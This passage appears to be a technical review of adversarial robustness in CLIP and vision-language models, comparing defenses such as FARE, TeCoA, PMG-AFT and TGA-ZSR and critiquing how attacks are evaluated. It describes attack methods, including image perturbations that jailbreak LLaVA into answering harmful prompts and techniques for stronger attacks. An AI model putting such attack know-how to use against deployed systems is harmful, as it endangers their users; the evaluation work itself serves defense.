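A zero-shot test is meant to predict performance on tasks that nobody had in mind during training. It does this less well if researchers choose settings by looking at the test results. Schlarmann and colleagues chose FARE's learning rate partly by its average accuracy on the 13 zero-shot datasets. Waseda and colleagues tested QT-AFT with four values of λ, the weight of the caption loss, and report average robust accuracies of 24.7%, 24.9%, 25.8% and 24.4% on the evaluation datasets. Their default is the value that gave 25.8%, though they don't say they chose it for this reason. If someone picks the best-scoring of four settings that are actually equally good, its score will on average be too high by about one standard deviation of the noise.

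Other groups avoided the problem. Xing and colleagues decided when to stop training by measuring robustness on Tiny-ImageNet, which isn't among their 14 test datasets. Yu and colleagues set aside 20% of Tiny-ImageNet's training images to choose α and β, the weights of TGA-ZSR's two attention terms.

Their results also show that TGA-ZSR's robustness can depend heavily on tuning. With β at 0.05, raising α from 0.08 to 0.09 lowers its average robust accuracy under PGD from 42.0% to 32.3%, which erases its 9.58-point lead over PMG-AFT (32.5%). A method this sensitive needs careful tuning for each new training set, so other researchers who use the default values will probably underestimate its robustness. Conversely, comparing a carefully tuned TGA-ZSR with an untuned PMG-AFT would favor TGA-ZSR.

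### Comparing models with the same clean accuracy

Most methods can trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy, for instance through the training budget. A model with higher robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy may therefore just be at a different point on the same trade-off. To compare the methods themselves, one would train several versions of each and compare those with equal clean accuracy.

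Published results allow a comparison at similar clean accuracy in a few cases. FARE⁴ and TeCoA⁴ were trained with the same perturbation budget, but FARE⁴'s clean accuracy on the 13 zero-shot datasets is 6.9 points higher. TeCoA² is closer, at 60.0% to FARE⁴'s 61.1%. FARE⁴'s robust accuracy is higher than TeCoA²'s by 2.3 points at 2/255 and 5.4 points at 4/255, or by 1.6 and 3.1 points without PCAM. FARE therefore looks better on zero-shot datasets at 4/255 than in the usual comparison with TeCoA⁴, where it leads by only half a point. TeCoA models trained with budgets between 2/255 and 4/255 might narrow the gap.

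AdvFLYP without its added penalties also has almost the same clean accuracy as PMG-AFT (54.27% versus 54.25%), and its robust accuracy is 0.1 points higher under PGD and 1.1 points higher under AutoAttack. With the penalties, AdvFLYP is more accurate than PMG-AFT on both clean and attacked images, so its advantage doesn't depend on how one weighs clean accuracy against robustness.

Some papers average clean and robust accuracy, which hardly penalizes a model for having no defense. In Yu and colleagues' ablation, the original CLIP averages 34.7%, from 64.4% on clean images and 4.9% under attack. A model adversarially trained with the classification loss alone averages 37.2%, only 2.5 points higher, although its accuracy under attack is six times as high.

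## What training against one perturbation norm leaves open

Researchers usually train and test robust CLIP models on ℓ∞ perturbations of 1/255 to 4/255. A model that does well on these tests may still fail if an attacker makes larger changes, concentrates them in a few pixels or shifts the whole picture slightly to one side.

### Why researchers use small ℓ∞ budgets

Convenience is one reason to use the ℓ∞ norm, since PGD's projection only has to clip each value. But Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) call the projection trivial for the ℓ2 norm too in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, since the attack just scales the change down to the permitted length. Of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, only ℓ1 needs a special projection algorithm.

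Comparability probably matters more, because a new method has to beat earlier ones and using their settings makes the comparison easier. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), for example, uses a budget of 1/255 because TeCoA did and 2/255 because FARE did.

Small ℓ∞ changes are also hard to see, because no single pixel can stand out, whereas an ℓ2 budget of 1.52 would let an attacker turn one black pixel light gray. Schlarmann and colleagues describe changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible and changes of 4/255 as ones a user could notice by looking closely. At these sizes, an attacked photograph of a beagle still clearly shows a beagle, so any change from a correct label to a different one is an error.

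A fixed ℓ∞ budget is a good minimum test of robustness against an attacker who can edit an image file. It is less relevant to an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign, because that attacker can't adjust every pixel by one level.

Passing a robustness test under one pixel norm doesn't show that a model withstands every change people would overlook, because pixel norms are a poor measure of what people notice. Suppose an attacker takes a picture that is black on the left and white on the right, and moves the edge by one pixel. Few people would notice, but 224 pixels switch between black and white. The change has an ℓ∞ size of 1, which is 255 times the smallest usual budget, and an ℓ2 length of 25.9. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) also note that pixel norms capture similarity of meaning poorly, in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*.

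### What an ℓ∞ budget covers in other norms

For an image with n channel values, every change δ satisfies

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

The first two sizes are equal if only one value changes, and the last two are equal if all values change by the same amount. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, √n is about 388. The table uses this to convert common ℓ∞ budgets, and its last column gives the largest ℓ2 budget that fits within each one.

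| ℓ∞ budget | Longest ℓ2 change permitted | Largest ℓ1 change permitted | ℓ2 budget fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.52 | 590 | 0.004 |
| 2/255 | 3.04 | 1,181 | 0.008 |
| 4/255 | 6.09 | 2,361 | 0.016 |
| 12/255 | 18.26 | 7,084 | 0.047 |

A model that resists every ℓ∞ change of 4/255 resists some changes with an ℓ2 length of 6.09, but it is only guaranteed to resist all ℓ2 changes up to a length of 4/255, or about 0.016. Changing a single channel value by five levels exceeds that length. Few models would fail because of such a change, so their actual robustness to ℓ2 attacks may extend much further than the guarantee, and measuring it requires testing them with ℓ2 attacks.

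A patch, which replaces part of the image with arbitrary colors, far exceeds both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. A 22-by-22-pixel square covers about 1% of the image and contains 1,452 channel values. Changing each of these values by half the full range gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.5, or about 127 levels, and an ℓ2 size of 19. The patch resembles an ordinary attack only in the ℓ1 norm, where its size is 726, compared with 590 for changing every value in the image by one level.

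### Universal perturbations and patches

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested FARE and TeCoA encoders with universal perturbations, where the attacker applies one fixed change to every image. They optimized this change on ImageNet photographs to make the embeddings of altered images differ from those of the originals. They used up to 64 public CLIP encoders but none of the encoders they later attacked, so the attacker needs neither access to the target encoder's weights nor advance knowledge of the image.

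They made three kinds of perturbation:

- The ℓ∞ perturbation has a fixed budget of 12/255.
- The ℓ2 perturbation has no fixed budget, but the optimization adds a penalty c · ‖δ‖₂ for its length.
- The patch produces the image x′ = m ⊙ Δ + (1 − m) ⊙ x, where Δ is the pattern, m is a mask with values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one. The optimization penalizes the area of the mask and any roughness in the mask or pattern.

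The success rate is the share of clean accuracy the model loses, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. The table gives average percentages over eight datasets for encoders trained at 2/255. The column for undefended models averages nine ordinary CLIP encoders under the 64-encoder version of each attack. The tests on robust encoders appear to use the same version.

| Universal perturbation | Undefended CLIP | FARE² | TeCoA² |
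|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 12/255 | 75.6 | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| ℓ2, penalized length | 89.7 | 58.3 | 27.0 |
| Patch, penalized area | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.8 |

The robust encoders resist the ℓ∞ perturbation well, although it is six times as large as the perturbations they trained on. They would not withstand a white-box attack of that size fitted to each image, since such an attack already reduces FARE²'s average zero-shot accuracy to 20.5% at 4/255.

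Adversarial training partly protects against the ℓ2 perturbation, and the results vary greatly by dataset. On ImageNet, the attack's success rate is 47.4% against FARE² and 13.9% against TeCoA². On CIFAR-100, the rates are 93.1% and 46.0%.

Training made no difference against the patch. Even the lower rates on some datasets reflect a complete failure. On CIFAR-10, FARE² loses 88.8% of its clean accuracy, which Schlarmann and colleagues measured as 89.5%. That leaves about 10%, the score a model would get by giving every image the same label, since the dataset has ten classes. The same calculation leaves about 10% on STL-10, which also has ten classes.

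The attacks in the three rows are not equal in size. The ℓ∞ perturbation can have an ℓ2 length of up to 18.3. If the ℓ2 perturbation was longer than that, its size, rather than the norm, may explain some of its greater success.

The patch may have been quite large, because the penalty on its area was mild. In the 64-encoder version, covering a quarter of the image adds only about 0.13 to the loss, whose main term is a cosine between −1 and 1. That version's patch had a 96.0% success rate against undefended models, compared with 55.9% for the version with 32 encoders and twice the area penalty. Part of the difference may come from a larger patch, and a patch that hides the object would fool a person too. The experiment therefore shows that ℓ∞ training doesn't protect against this patch, but not how small a patch could be and still succeed.

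### A white-box ℓ2 attack

Croce and colleagues tested a fixed ℓ2 budget on a different task, using NIGHTS, a dataset of human judgments about which of two images looks more like a reference image. CLIP makes the same choice by comparing embeddings. The attack alters the reference image with 100 steps of APGD, within either an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 3. All the robust encoders were trained only on ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. The table gives the percentage of choices that match the human judgments.

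| Encoder | Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | original | 81.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | FARE | 87.2 | 65.4 | 52.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | TeCoA | 89.1 | 74.9 | 72.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | original | 85.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | FARE | 91.1 | 71.8 | 70.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | TeCoA | 91.0 | 79.1 | 79.7 |

Robustness extends far beyond the guaranteed ℓ2 length of 0.016, and for three of the four robust encoders the ℓ2 attack is about as harmful as the ℓ∞ attack. This is less surprising than the conversion table suggests, because an ℓ2 change of length 3 spread evenly over the image moves each value by only about two levels, which is within the training budget. Even random noise of that length moves only about 4% of the values by more than four levels. An ℓ2 attack concentrated on a few pixels might work better, but APGD follows the gradient and may not find it.

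FARE's ViT-L/14 encoder is the exception. Its 52.2% is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The ViT-L/14 encoders also do worse under the ℓ2 attack on BAPPS, a dataset of small, distorted image patches. FARE's score drops from 14.2% under the ℓ∞ attack to 4.9% under the ℓ2 attack, and TeCoA's drops from 21.5% to 12.1%.

In this test, TeCoA is more robust than FARE to the norm not used in training, as it was to universal perturbations. Neither test measures white-box ℓ2 robustness in zero-shot classification, the task on which most of these methods report their gains.

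### Larger changes than in training

A model can also fail within the norm it was trained on if the attack exceeds the training budget. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, trained several methods on ImageNet at 1/255 and tested them at four budgets with 20-step PGD. Their own method also trains on broader categories, so a picture of a wolf must match "canine" as well as "wolf". The table gives average accuracies in percent for ViT-B/32 over 15 datasets, including ImageNet.

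| Method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.6 | 38.9 | 25.4 | 14.7 | 8.4 |
| PMG-AFT | 57.4 | 39.7 | 23.4 | 12.7 | 6.6 |
| FARE | 59.7 | 37.9 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| Dong and colleagues | 62.1 | 44.3 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 9.9 |

All four methods lose about four-fifths of their robust accuracy between 1/255 and 4/255. The ranking of the three older methods depends on the perturbation budget. FARE is best on clean images, PMG-AFT at 1/255, and TeCoA from 2/255 upward. PMG-AFT leads TeCoA by 0.8 points at 1/255 but trails it by two points at 2/255, so a test at 1/255 alone would not show the reversal.

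PMG-AFT is weak at the larger budgets because it was trained at a smaller one. When Dong and colleagues trained the models at 4/255 as well, PMG-AFT's accuracy under PGD at that budget rose from 6.6% to 17.0%, while TeCoA's rose only from 8.4% to 14.8%. With this training, the three older methods are almost tied under AutoAttack, at 13.0% for TeCoA, 13.3% for PMG-AFT and 13.4% for FARE. Training at the larger budget also lowers accuracy on clean images, from 52.6% to 37.7% for TeCoA and from 59.7% to 38.0% for FARE.

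Which model is more robust can also depend on the task. In zero-shot classification, FARE² and TeCoA² are nearly equal at 2/255, the budget they were trained with, and TeCoA² is clearly ahead at 4/255. In OpenFlamingo, Schlarmann and colleagues found that FARE² had a higher average score at 2/255 (19.7 against 17.9) but a lower one at 4/255 (11.9 against 13.3). In LLaVA, FARE² scored higher at both budgets.

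Jailbreak attacks that change the image much more also defeat the robust encoders. At 32/255, eight times the training budget, LLaVA complied with 16 of 40 harmful prompts using FARE⁴ and 14 using TeCoA⁴, about as many as with clean images. At 64/255, it complied with 23 using either robust encoder, compared with 36 using the original CLIP.

### Curves and distances

Plotting robust accuracy against the perturbation budget ε would show where the ranking of two methods reverses. Evaluators can draw this curve by running PGD or AutoAttack at several values of ε, or by using the perturbation sizes that an attack like DeepFool finds.

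Pintor and colleagues' attack finds these distances by adjusting the budget ε as it runs. While the model still classifies the image correctly, the attack raises ε, at first by the estimated distance to the boundary. Once the model misclassifies the image, the attack lowers ε by a small percentage to look for a smaller change. After each adjustment, it takes a gradient step and projects the image back into the new budget. The steps shrink over time, so the image settles close to the boundary.

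The attack works for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms and for ℓ0, the number of changed values, so evaluators could draw one curve for each norm. Pintor and colleagues tested it on networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In most cases, it found smaller changes than earlier ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks.

The median distance reduces the curve to a single number. If images that the model already gets wrong count as having a distance of zero, the median is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%. Linear interpolation between the accuracies in the table gives a median of about 0.2 brightness levels for TeCoA, 0.4 for PMG-AFT and FARE, and 0.7 for the method of Dong and colleagues. TeCoA has the lowest median because its clean accuracy is barely above 50%, so the median alone doesn't show that it is the most robust of the older methods at larger budgets.

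The area under the curve from zero to 4/255 takes all the budgets into account and equals the mean distance, with distances above four levels counted as four. By the same straight-line estimate, it is 1.10 levels for TeCoA and FARE, 1.08 for PMG-AFT and 1.24 for the method of Dong and colleagues. The three older methods are practically equal by this measure, so their different rankings at single budgets mostly reflect how their accuracy is split between small and large changes.

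### Training against several kinds of change

Researchers have trained ordinary image classifiers against several kinds of perturbation at once, but Huang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had explored this for CLIP. Little seems to have changed since. In May 2026, Liu and colleagues still trained and tested their prompt-based defense on ℓ∞ perturbations and left patches and physical attacks to future work. Results for robust CLIP models under worst-case shifts and rotations, or under attacks bounded by a perceptual distance, also seem scarce.

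A simple approach would be to run one attack of each kind on every training image and train on the result with the highest loss. With ℓ∞, ℓ2 and patch attacks, this would roughly triple the computation. That would be practical for short fine-tuning such as FARE's, which would still need less than 1% of the computation used to train CLIP originally. It would be a serious obstacle for ΔCLIP, which already needs about as much as that original training. Clean accuracy might also fall further, since the encoder would have to ignore more kinds of change.

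A perceptual distance could replace pixel norms as the attack budget, and robust encoders look like good candidates for measuring it. In tests by Croce and colleagues, these encoders agreed with human judgments more often than the original CLIP did. But using CLIP's own embeddings to limit attacks on CLIP would be circular. An attack succeeds by moving the image's embedding, so a limit on that movement would exclude the most effective attacks. A separate encoder would reduce this problem. The adversarially trained version of DINO, an image encoder trained without text, is one option and matched the human choice on 90.9% of clean NIGHTS examples.

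## How adversarially trained CLIP models hold up under stronger attacks

A stronger attack can find adversarial images that a weaker one misses within the same ℓ∞ budget. At a budget of 1/255, replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowers robust accuracy by only one or two points for most fine-tuned CLIP models, but it changes the ranking for a few.

### Why a standard white-box attack is already adaptive

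An adaptive attack on a fine-tuned model requires no extra work, because the new weights are the only part of the defense that remains at run time. FARE trains with a frozen copy of the original encoder, TGA-ZSR with attention maps, and AdvFLYP with web texts, but the finished classifiers use none of these as a defense and run the same way as the original CLIP. Every step before the final choice of class is deterministic and has usable derivatives, so the gradient of the classification loss already passes through the whole defense.

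The attacker doesn't have to know the training loss. Xing and colleagues attack every model at test time by raising the cross-entropy for the true class, however the model was trained. But the attack does need the same class texts as the classifier. If the classifier averages several descriptions per class, like those SAFT uses in training, the attack has to use the same average.

An attack on the right function still has to come close to the worst permitted image. How close it gets depends on its loss, step size, number of steps and numerical precision.

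### Signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking often comes from an added component, such as a rounding step or random noise, but a model's weights alone can also cause it. When training uses a weak attack, the optimizer can lower the training loss either by making the model robust or by reshaping the loss surface around each image so that gradients point the attack in the wrong direction. TeCoA, PMG-AFT, TGA-ZSR, AGFT and AdvFLYP all train with two PGD steps, so gradient masking is a real possibility for them.

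Some results show that an attack is failing, because a working attack could not produce them. PGD with many steps should beat FGSM, which takes only one. If it doesn't, the later steps are following useless gradients. A plateau after twenty or fifty steps is less suspicious, since it also occurs when the search has converged. A black-box attack, which doesn't use the target model's gradients or weights, shouldn't beat a white-box attack, because the white-box attacker has all the same information and more. Accuracy should also reach zero at a very large ε, where the attacker can replace the photograph with any other picture, unless the model gives every image the same answer, as FARE⁴ appears to do on PCAM. No attack can change the output of such a model.

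FARE passes a simple check, which is that black-box attacks should do less damage than white-box ones. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked COCO photographs at 4/255 using the original CLIP encoder, then gave them to LLaVA with FARE⁴. The captions scored 108.8 when the attack had targeted OpenFlamingo and 105.3 when it had targeted LLaVA, compared with 40.9 under a white-box attack on FARE⁴ itself. The test is lenient, though, because the black-box attacks exploit weaknesses of the original encoder. Images attacked using another robust encoder, such as TeCoA⁴, would be harder to withstand.

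The undefended CLIP model is a good control for the attacks because its true robust accuracy is close to zero. On STL-10 at 1/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.00% in Xing's test and 0.03% in the test by Yu and colleagues. Any accuracy that remains under PGD on this dataset therefore reflects a failure of the attack. Xing's PGD is the strongest despite using the fewest steps. It leaves 11.3% accuracy after ten steps, compared with 26.1% for Yu's 100-step version and 33.1% for the 20-step version used by Cui and colleagues. Yu and Cui both set the step size to 1/255, the whole budget, which is too coarse for fine adjustments however many steps they run.

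The same control reveals a problem with Xing's Carlini-Wagner test. On StanfordCars, the undefended model scores 2.36% at 1/255, 2.30% at 2/255 and 2.41% at 4/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255. PGD reduces the same model's accuracy to at most 0.03% at each of these budgets. The Carlini-Wagner attack apparently fails on about 2% of the car photographs for reasons unrelated to robustness, so the 2.2% that Xing and colleagues report for FARE at 4/255 probably doesn't reflect robustness either.

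### From PGD to AutoAttack

The table below gives Xing's results as percentages, averaged over 14 datasets, for models trained at 1/255. C-W stands for Carlini-Wagner and AA for AutoAttack.

| Method | PGD, 1/255 | C-W, 1/255 | AA, 1/255 | PGD, 2/255 | AA, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 21.92 | 23.35 | 20.97 | 4.88 | 3.42 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| TeCoA | 33.77 | 33.04 | 32.17 | 17.89 | 16.57 | 4.40 | 2.49 |
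| PMG-AFT | 35.85 | 34.87 | 33.89 | 18.66 | 17.00 | 4.44 | 2.26 |
| TGA-ZSR | 37.93 | 38.24 | 0.07 | 9.31 | 0.02 | 1.09 | 0.02 |
| AdvFLYP | 35.99 | 35.90 | 34.94 | 19.94 | 19.01 | 6.18 | 4.15 |
| AdvFLYP, regularized | 39.15 | 38.30 | 37.74 | 22.02 | 20.35 | 6.45 | 3.98 |

Every model except TGA-ZSR loses at most two points when the attack changes from PGD to AutoAttack at 1/255. Regularized AdvFLYP loses 1.4 points and PMG-AFT loses 2.0, so AdvFLYP's lead over PMG-AFT grows from 3.3 to 3.9 points. A lead that came from masked gradients would tend to disappear under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that doesn't use gradients.

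PGD is a much less reliable measure of robustness at 4/255, four times the training budget. At that strength, accuracy under AutoAttack is 38% lower in relative terms than under PGD for regularized AdvFLYP, 43% lower for TeCoA and 49% lower for PMG-AFT. On EuroSAT, TeCoA's accuracy is 5.25% under PGD but 0.08% under AutoAttack. Under PGD, PMG-AFT is slightly ahead of TeCoA and regularized AdvFLYP is ahead of plain AdvFLYP, but both orders reverse under AutoAttack. These differences are all below 0.3 points, so it makes more sense to treat them as ties.

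In these tests, every model has a higher average accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack than under PGD at both 2/255 and 4/255, so Carlini-Wagner isn't reliably the stronger attack.

In Yu's tests at 1/255, the accuracy of TeCoA and PMG-AFT also drops by less than two points between PGD and AutoAttack. FARE, by contrast, is more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD on 14 of 16 datasets. Such a consistent increase suggests that the two tests used different FARE models or processed the images differently.

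### The collapse of TGA-ZSR

AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of Xing's TGA-ZSR model to 0.07%, close to undefended CLIP's 0.05%, although the model keeps about 38% under the other two attacks. Xing and colleagues suggest that TGA-ZSR may have overfitted to the training budget, since its accuracy under PGD drops by three quarters when the attack budget doubles. But such overfitting can't explain the AutoAttack result, which was measured at the training budget of 1/255.

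Overfitting to the training attack is a more plausible explanation. Two-step PGD with a step size equal to the budget produces mostly coarse changes, and the model may have learned to resist those but not the finer changes AutoAttack makes as its steps shrink. A mistake in the test, such as loading the wrong weights for AutoAttack, is also possible.

By contrast, the TGA-ZSR model trained by Cui and colleagues reaches 40.8% accuracy under PGD and 39.9% under AutoAttack, and still reaches 26.6% under PGD at 2/255. Both groups used the same training set and budget. One possible difference is β, the weight of the penalty that preserves attention maps on clean images.

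Yu and colleagues' model with β = 0.05 leads PMG-AFT by more than nine points under both PGD and Carlini-Wagner, but they ran AutoAttack on a model with a lower β, so their results don't show whether that lead holds under AutoAttack. The β = 0.05 model also seems to be robust mainly at the perturbation budget it was trained on. They report an average of 20.5% for it over budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. If its result at 1/255 is the 42.1% from their main test, it averages only 9.6% at the two larger budgets, compared with 12.7% for PMG-AFT by the same calculation.

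Running AutoAttack's four components separately on the model with β = 0.05 would help settle this. If Square succeeded where the gradient attacks failed, that would be strong evidence of gradient masking.

### AGFT and the choice of loss

AGFT still leads under AutoAttack, but by a smaller margin. The next table shows Cui's results, averaged over 15 datasets, for models trained and tested at the same perturbation budget. GLADIATOR is a 2025 fine-tuning method designed to make the model's gradients smaller.

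| Method | PGD, 1/255 | C-W, 1/255 | AA, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 | C-W, 4/255 | AA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 38.5 | 37.6 | 37.0 | 14.8 | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| PMG-AFT | 41.7 | 40.6 | 40.1 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| TGA-ZSR | 40.8 | 40.3 | 39.9 | 21.1 | 20.7 | 19.8 |
| GLADIATOR | 43.5 | 42.5 | 41.9 | 18.3 | 16.2 | 13.8 |
| AGFT | 46.6 | 43.1 | 42.8 | 25.0 | 21.9 | 21.3 |

At 1/255, AGFT scores 3.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while the other methods score 0.9 to 1.6 points lower. Its lead over GLADIATOR, the next best, falls from 3.1 points to 0.9. On ViT-B/16, AGFT's lead over PMG-AFT also falls, from 2.8 points to 0.8. At 4/255, GLADIATOR also does much worse under AutoAttack, and its lead over TeCoA falls from 3.5 points to 0.5.

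Nearly all of AGFT's drop in accuracy at 1/255 already occurs under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which suggests that the cause is PGD's use of cross-entropy loss. AGFT trains the encoder to make unconfident predictions. Its average confidence on clean images is 24%, compared with 54% for TeCoA, so most of the probability is spread over other classes. Raising the cross-entropy then pushes the image toward a mixture of many wrong class names, while the Carlini-Wagner loss pushes it toward the most likely wrong class, which is a more direct way to change the label. The gradient correctly shows how to raise the cross-entropy, so this isn't gradient masking in the strict sense, but a higher cross-entropy is a poor proxy for errors. PGD therefore overstates AGFT's robustness more than that of its competitors.

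Cui and colleagues also average accuracy over 15 attacks, where AGFT scores 52.3% and PMG-AFT 48.7%. This average is a poor measure of robustness because 11 of the 15 attacks are weaker against AGFT than plain PGD is. Six are targeted attacks, which try to make the model predict a random or unlikely wrong class. They leave AGFT with 58% to 60% accuracy, close to its clean accuracy of 61.4%. An attacker would choose the strongest attack for each image, so adding weak attacks to a test should never raise the reported robustness.

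### Precision and attacks on larger models

Attacks on models like LLaVA need far more computation than attacks on CLIP alone, so evaluators save time by using half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32. The smallest positive number it can store is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. In the dog-and-cat example, the gradient of the cosine gap averages 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per channel value. If the dog leads by 0.1, the cat's probability is about 0.000045, and the cross-entropy gradient averages 100 × 0.000045 × 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is barely large enough to store. If the dog leads by 0.12, the gradient averages 2 × 10⁻⁸, and most entries round to zero unless the evaluator scales up the loss. Without that scaling, the attack would fail on the images the model is most confident about.

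Schlarmann and colleagues therefore use both formats in the attacks on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo with which they evaluate FARE:

1. They run APGD for 100 iterations at half precision against each of several reference texts. For captioning these are the five human captions of the image, and for questions the five most frequent human answers.
2. After each run, they drop the images whose score is already low enough. For captions the threshold is a CIDEr score of 10 on COCO and 2 on Flickr30k, and for questions it is zero.
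3. They attack the remaining images at single precision (32 bits), starting from the most damaging change found so far.
4. For questions, they add targeted single-precision attacks that try to make the model answer "Maybe" or "Word". On TextVQA they use only the first of these.

They compared this sequence with an older attack on OpenFlamingo, using 200 images per task. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

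| Encoder and task | Older attack, 2/255 | New sequence, 2/255 | Older attack, 4/255 | New sequence, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, COCO | 5.7 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| FARE⁴, COCO | 67.9 | 30.4 | 55.6 | 21.7 |
| Original CLIP, VQAv2 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| FARE⁴, VQAv2 | 38.0 | 26.3 | 29.8 | 21.4 |

The older attack would have made FARE⁴ look more than twice as robust on COCO as the new sequence does. The new sequence is also faster, averaging 40 minutes instead of just over five hours. The older attack already used single precision throughout, so the comparison can't show how much the single-precision stage matters. The improvement more likely comes from trying several reference texts. Measuring the effect of precision would require the scores before and after step 3.

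Both attacks reduce the original encoder's COCO scores to almost nothing, but they give very different results for FARE⁴. An attack must therefore be able to break an undefended model, but doing so doesn't show that it is strong enough to test a robust model.

The number of iterations also matters, especially when the attacker wants one exact output. With 500 iterations at 2/255, Schlarmann and colleagues made LLaVA with the original encoder print the chosen text in 89 of 150 attempts. A researcher who stopped there would have concluded that the undefended model was 41% robust, but with 10,000 iterations the attack succeeded every time. At 4/255, the attack succeeded every time with only 500 iterations.

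### Retests by other groups

TeCoA's published weights held up well when Schlarmann and colleagues retested them with a stronger attack. They measured 38.2% using the targeted DLR loss, whereas the original evaluation used the weaker untargeted version. Malik and colleagues ran the more demanding tests of FARE⁴. Their ensemble attack removed two-thirds of the caption score that remained after a single attack.

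The comparisons of PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR by the Xing, Cui and Waseda groups are less direct because these groups retrained the models. They therefore tested the training recipes rather than the weights behind the original claims.

All these retests come from papers that promote their own method or training recipe. The researchers have reason to attack competing models thoroughly, but they generally run the same standard attacks on every model. Tramèr and colleagues instead designed an attack by hand for each defense. A plain fine-tuned encoder gives an attacker less to exploit than the defenses they broke, but a similar study of CLIP models could resolve cases like TGA-ZSR.

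### ArmorCLIP: old attacks on a new model

Even AutoAttack is of little use for evaluating a model if it is run on a different one. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) report in *ArmorCLIP* that fine-tuning raised the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/32 on attacked images from 4% to 43.5%. They made the attacked images in two ways, either by applying FGSM, DeepFool and AutoAttack in turn or by averaging the images from three separate attacks. They fine-tuned CLIP on these images and tested it on a validation set of the same kind, but they describe no new attack on the fine-tuned model.

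The 43.5% therefore measures resistance to attacks made against the model before fine-tuning. Each image was altered to fool the original weights, and fine-tuning changes those weights. The fine-tuned model may then label the old image correctly, while a new attack of the same size could still succeed. Fine-tuning is particularly likely to restore the right label on DeepFool's images because that attack stops just past the decision boundary.

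Testing a model on images attacked using the original encoder can overstate its robustness. In the black-box check on FARE⁴, such images did far less damage than a new attack. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on clean images only, its average accuracy under a new AutoAttack run was 0.25%, so changing the weights alone is not a defense. The true robust accuracy of Li's model on the validation images could be anywhere from zero to 43.5%.

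Li and colleagues also give no ε, and the size of the changes is hard to guess because they chain attacks. If AutoAttack starts from an image that FGSM has already moved by ε, the total change can reach 2ε. They write that DeepFool makes FGSM's perturbation smaller, but DeepFool searches for the smallest change that gives its starting image a different label. If FGSM has already caused an error, that new label may be the correct one.

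Li and colleagues also don't report clean accuracy after fine-tuning. They describe the validation set once as a mixture of clean and attacked images and elsewhere as attacked images only. Nearly all the images must have been attacked, because the original CLIP scored only 4% on this set, while it correctly labels about 85% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 57% of clean CIFAR-100 images. The result is therefore almost no guide to how the fine-tuned model handles clean images.

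Li and colleagues also report 98% accuracy, but for a different model. They used CLIP to compute features of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 test images, then trained four classifiers on 80% of these features and tested them on the rest. A neural network reached 98%, and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, reached 94%. These classifiers learned from labeled CIFAR-10 images, so the test isn't zero-shot, and the attacks targeted CLIP, not the new classifiers.

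The split between training and test data may have made the task even easier. Each photograph comes in four versions, one clean and three attacked. If Li and colleagues split the versions at random, 99% of test items have another version of the same photograph in the training set. XGBoost's accuracy fell from 94% to 85.26% on photographs that they describe as new. The lower figure matches 81 correct answers out of 95, which gives a 95% interval of about ±7 points, so the drop is unlikely to be chance.

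Many of the attacked images were not adversarial. The attacks on CLIP succeeded on 36% of images with FGSM, 83% with DeepFool and 95% with AutoAttack, so CLIP itself probably still labeled most of the FGSM images correctly. Even 95% is low for an undefended model. In Xing's test at 1/255, AutoAttack reduced the same type of CLIP model to 0.00% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues may have used a smaller budget, a reduced version of AutoAttack or a different definition of success. Running the full AutoAttack ensemble on the fine-tuned weights at a stated ε, and also reporting clean accuracy, would make the results comparable with those of TeCoA or FARE.

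## Test-time defenses and attackers who know about them

A test-time defense corrects the incoming image, its embedding or the text prompts each time someone uses CLIP, instead of training the encoder to be robust. Since 2025, papers on these defenses have often put them in the same tables as adversarially fine-tuned models and ranked them higher. *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness* (Brahma and Biswas, 2026), for example, compares both kinds on 15 datasets at an attack strength of 4/255. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* that test-time defenses need no costly retraining. Most also lose little clean accuracy. But the rankings usually come from unequal tests. The fine-tuned model is tested on images attacked using its own weights, while the test-time defense is tested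 on images made to fool CLIP without the defense.

### TTC: attacking the image again

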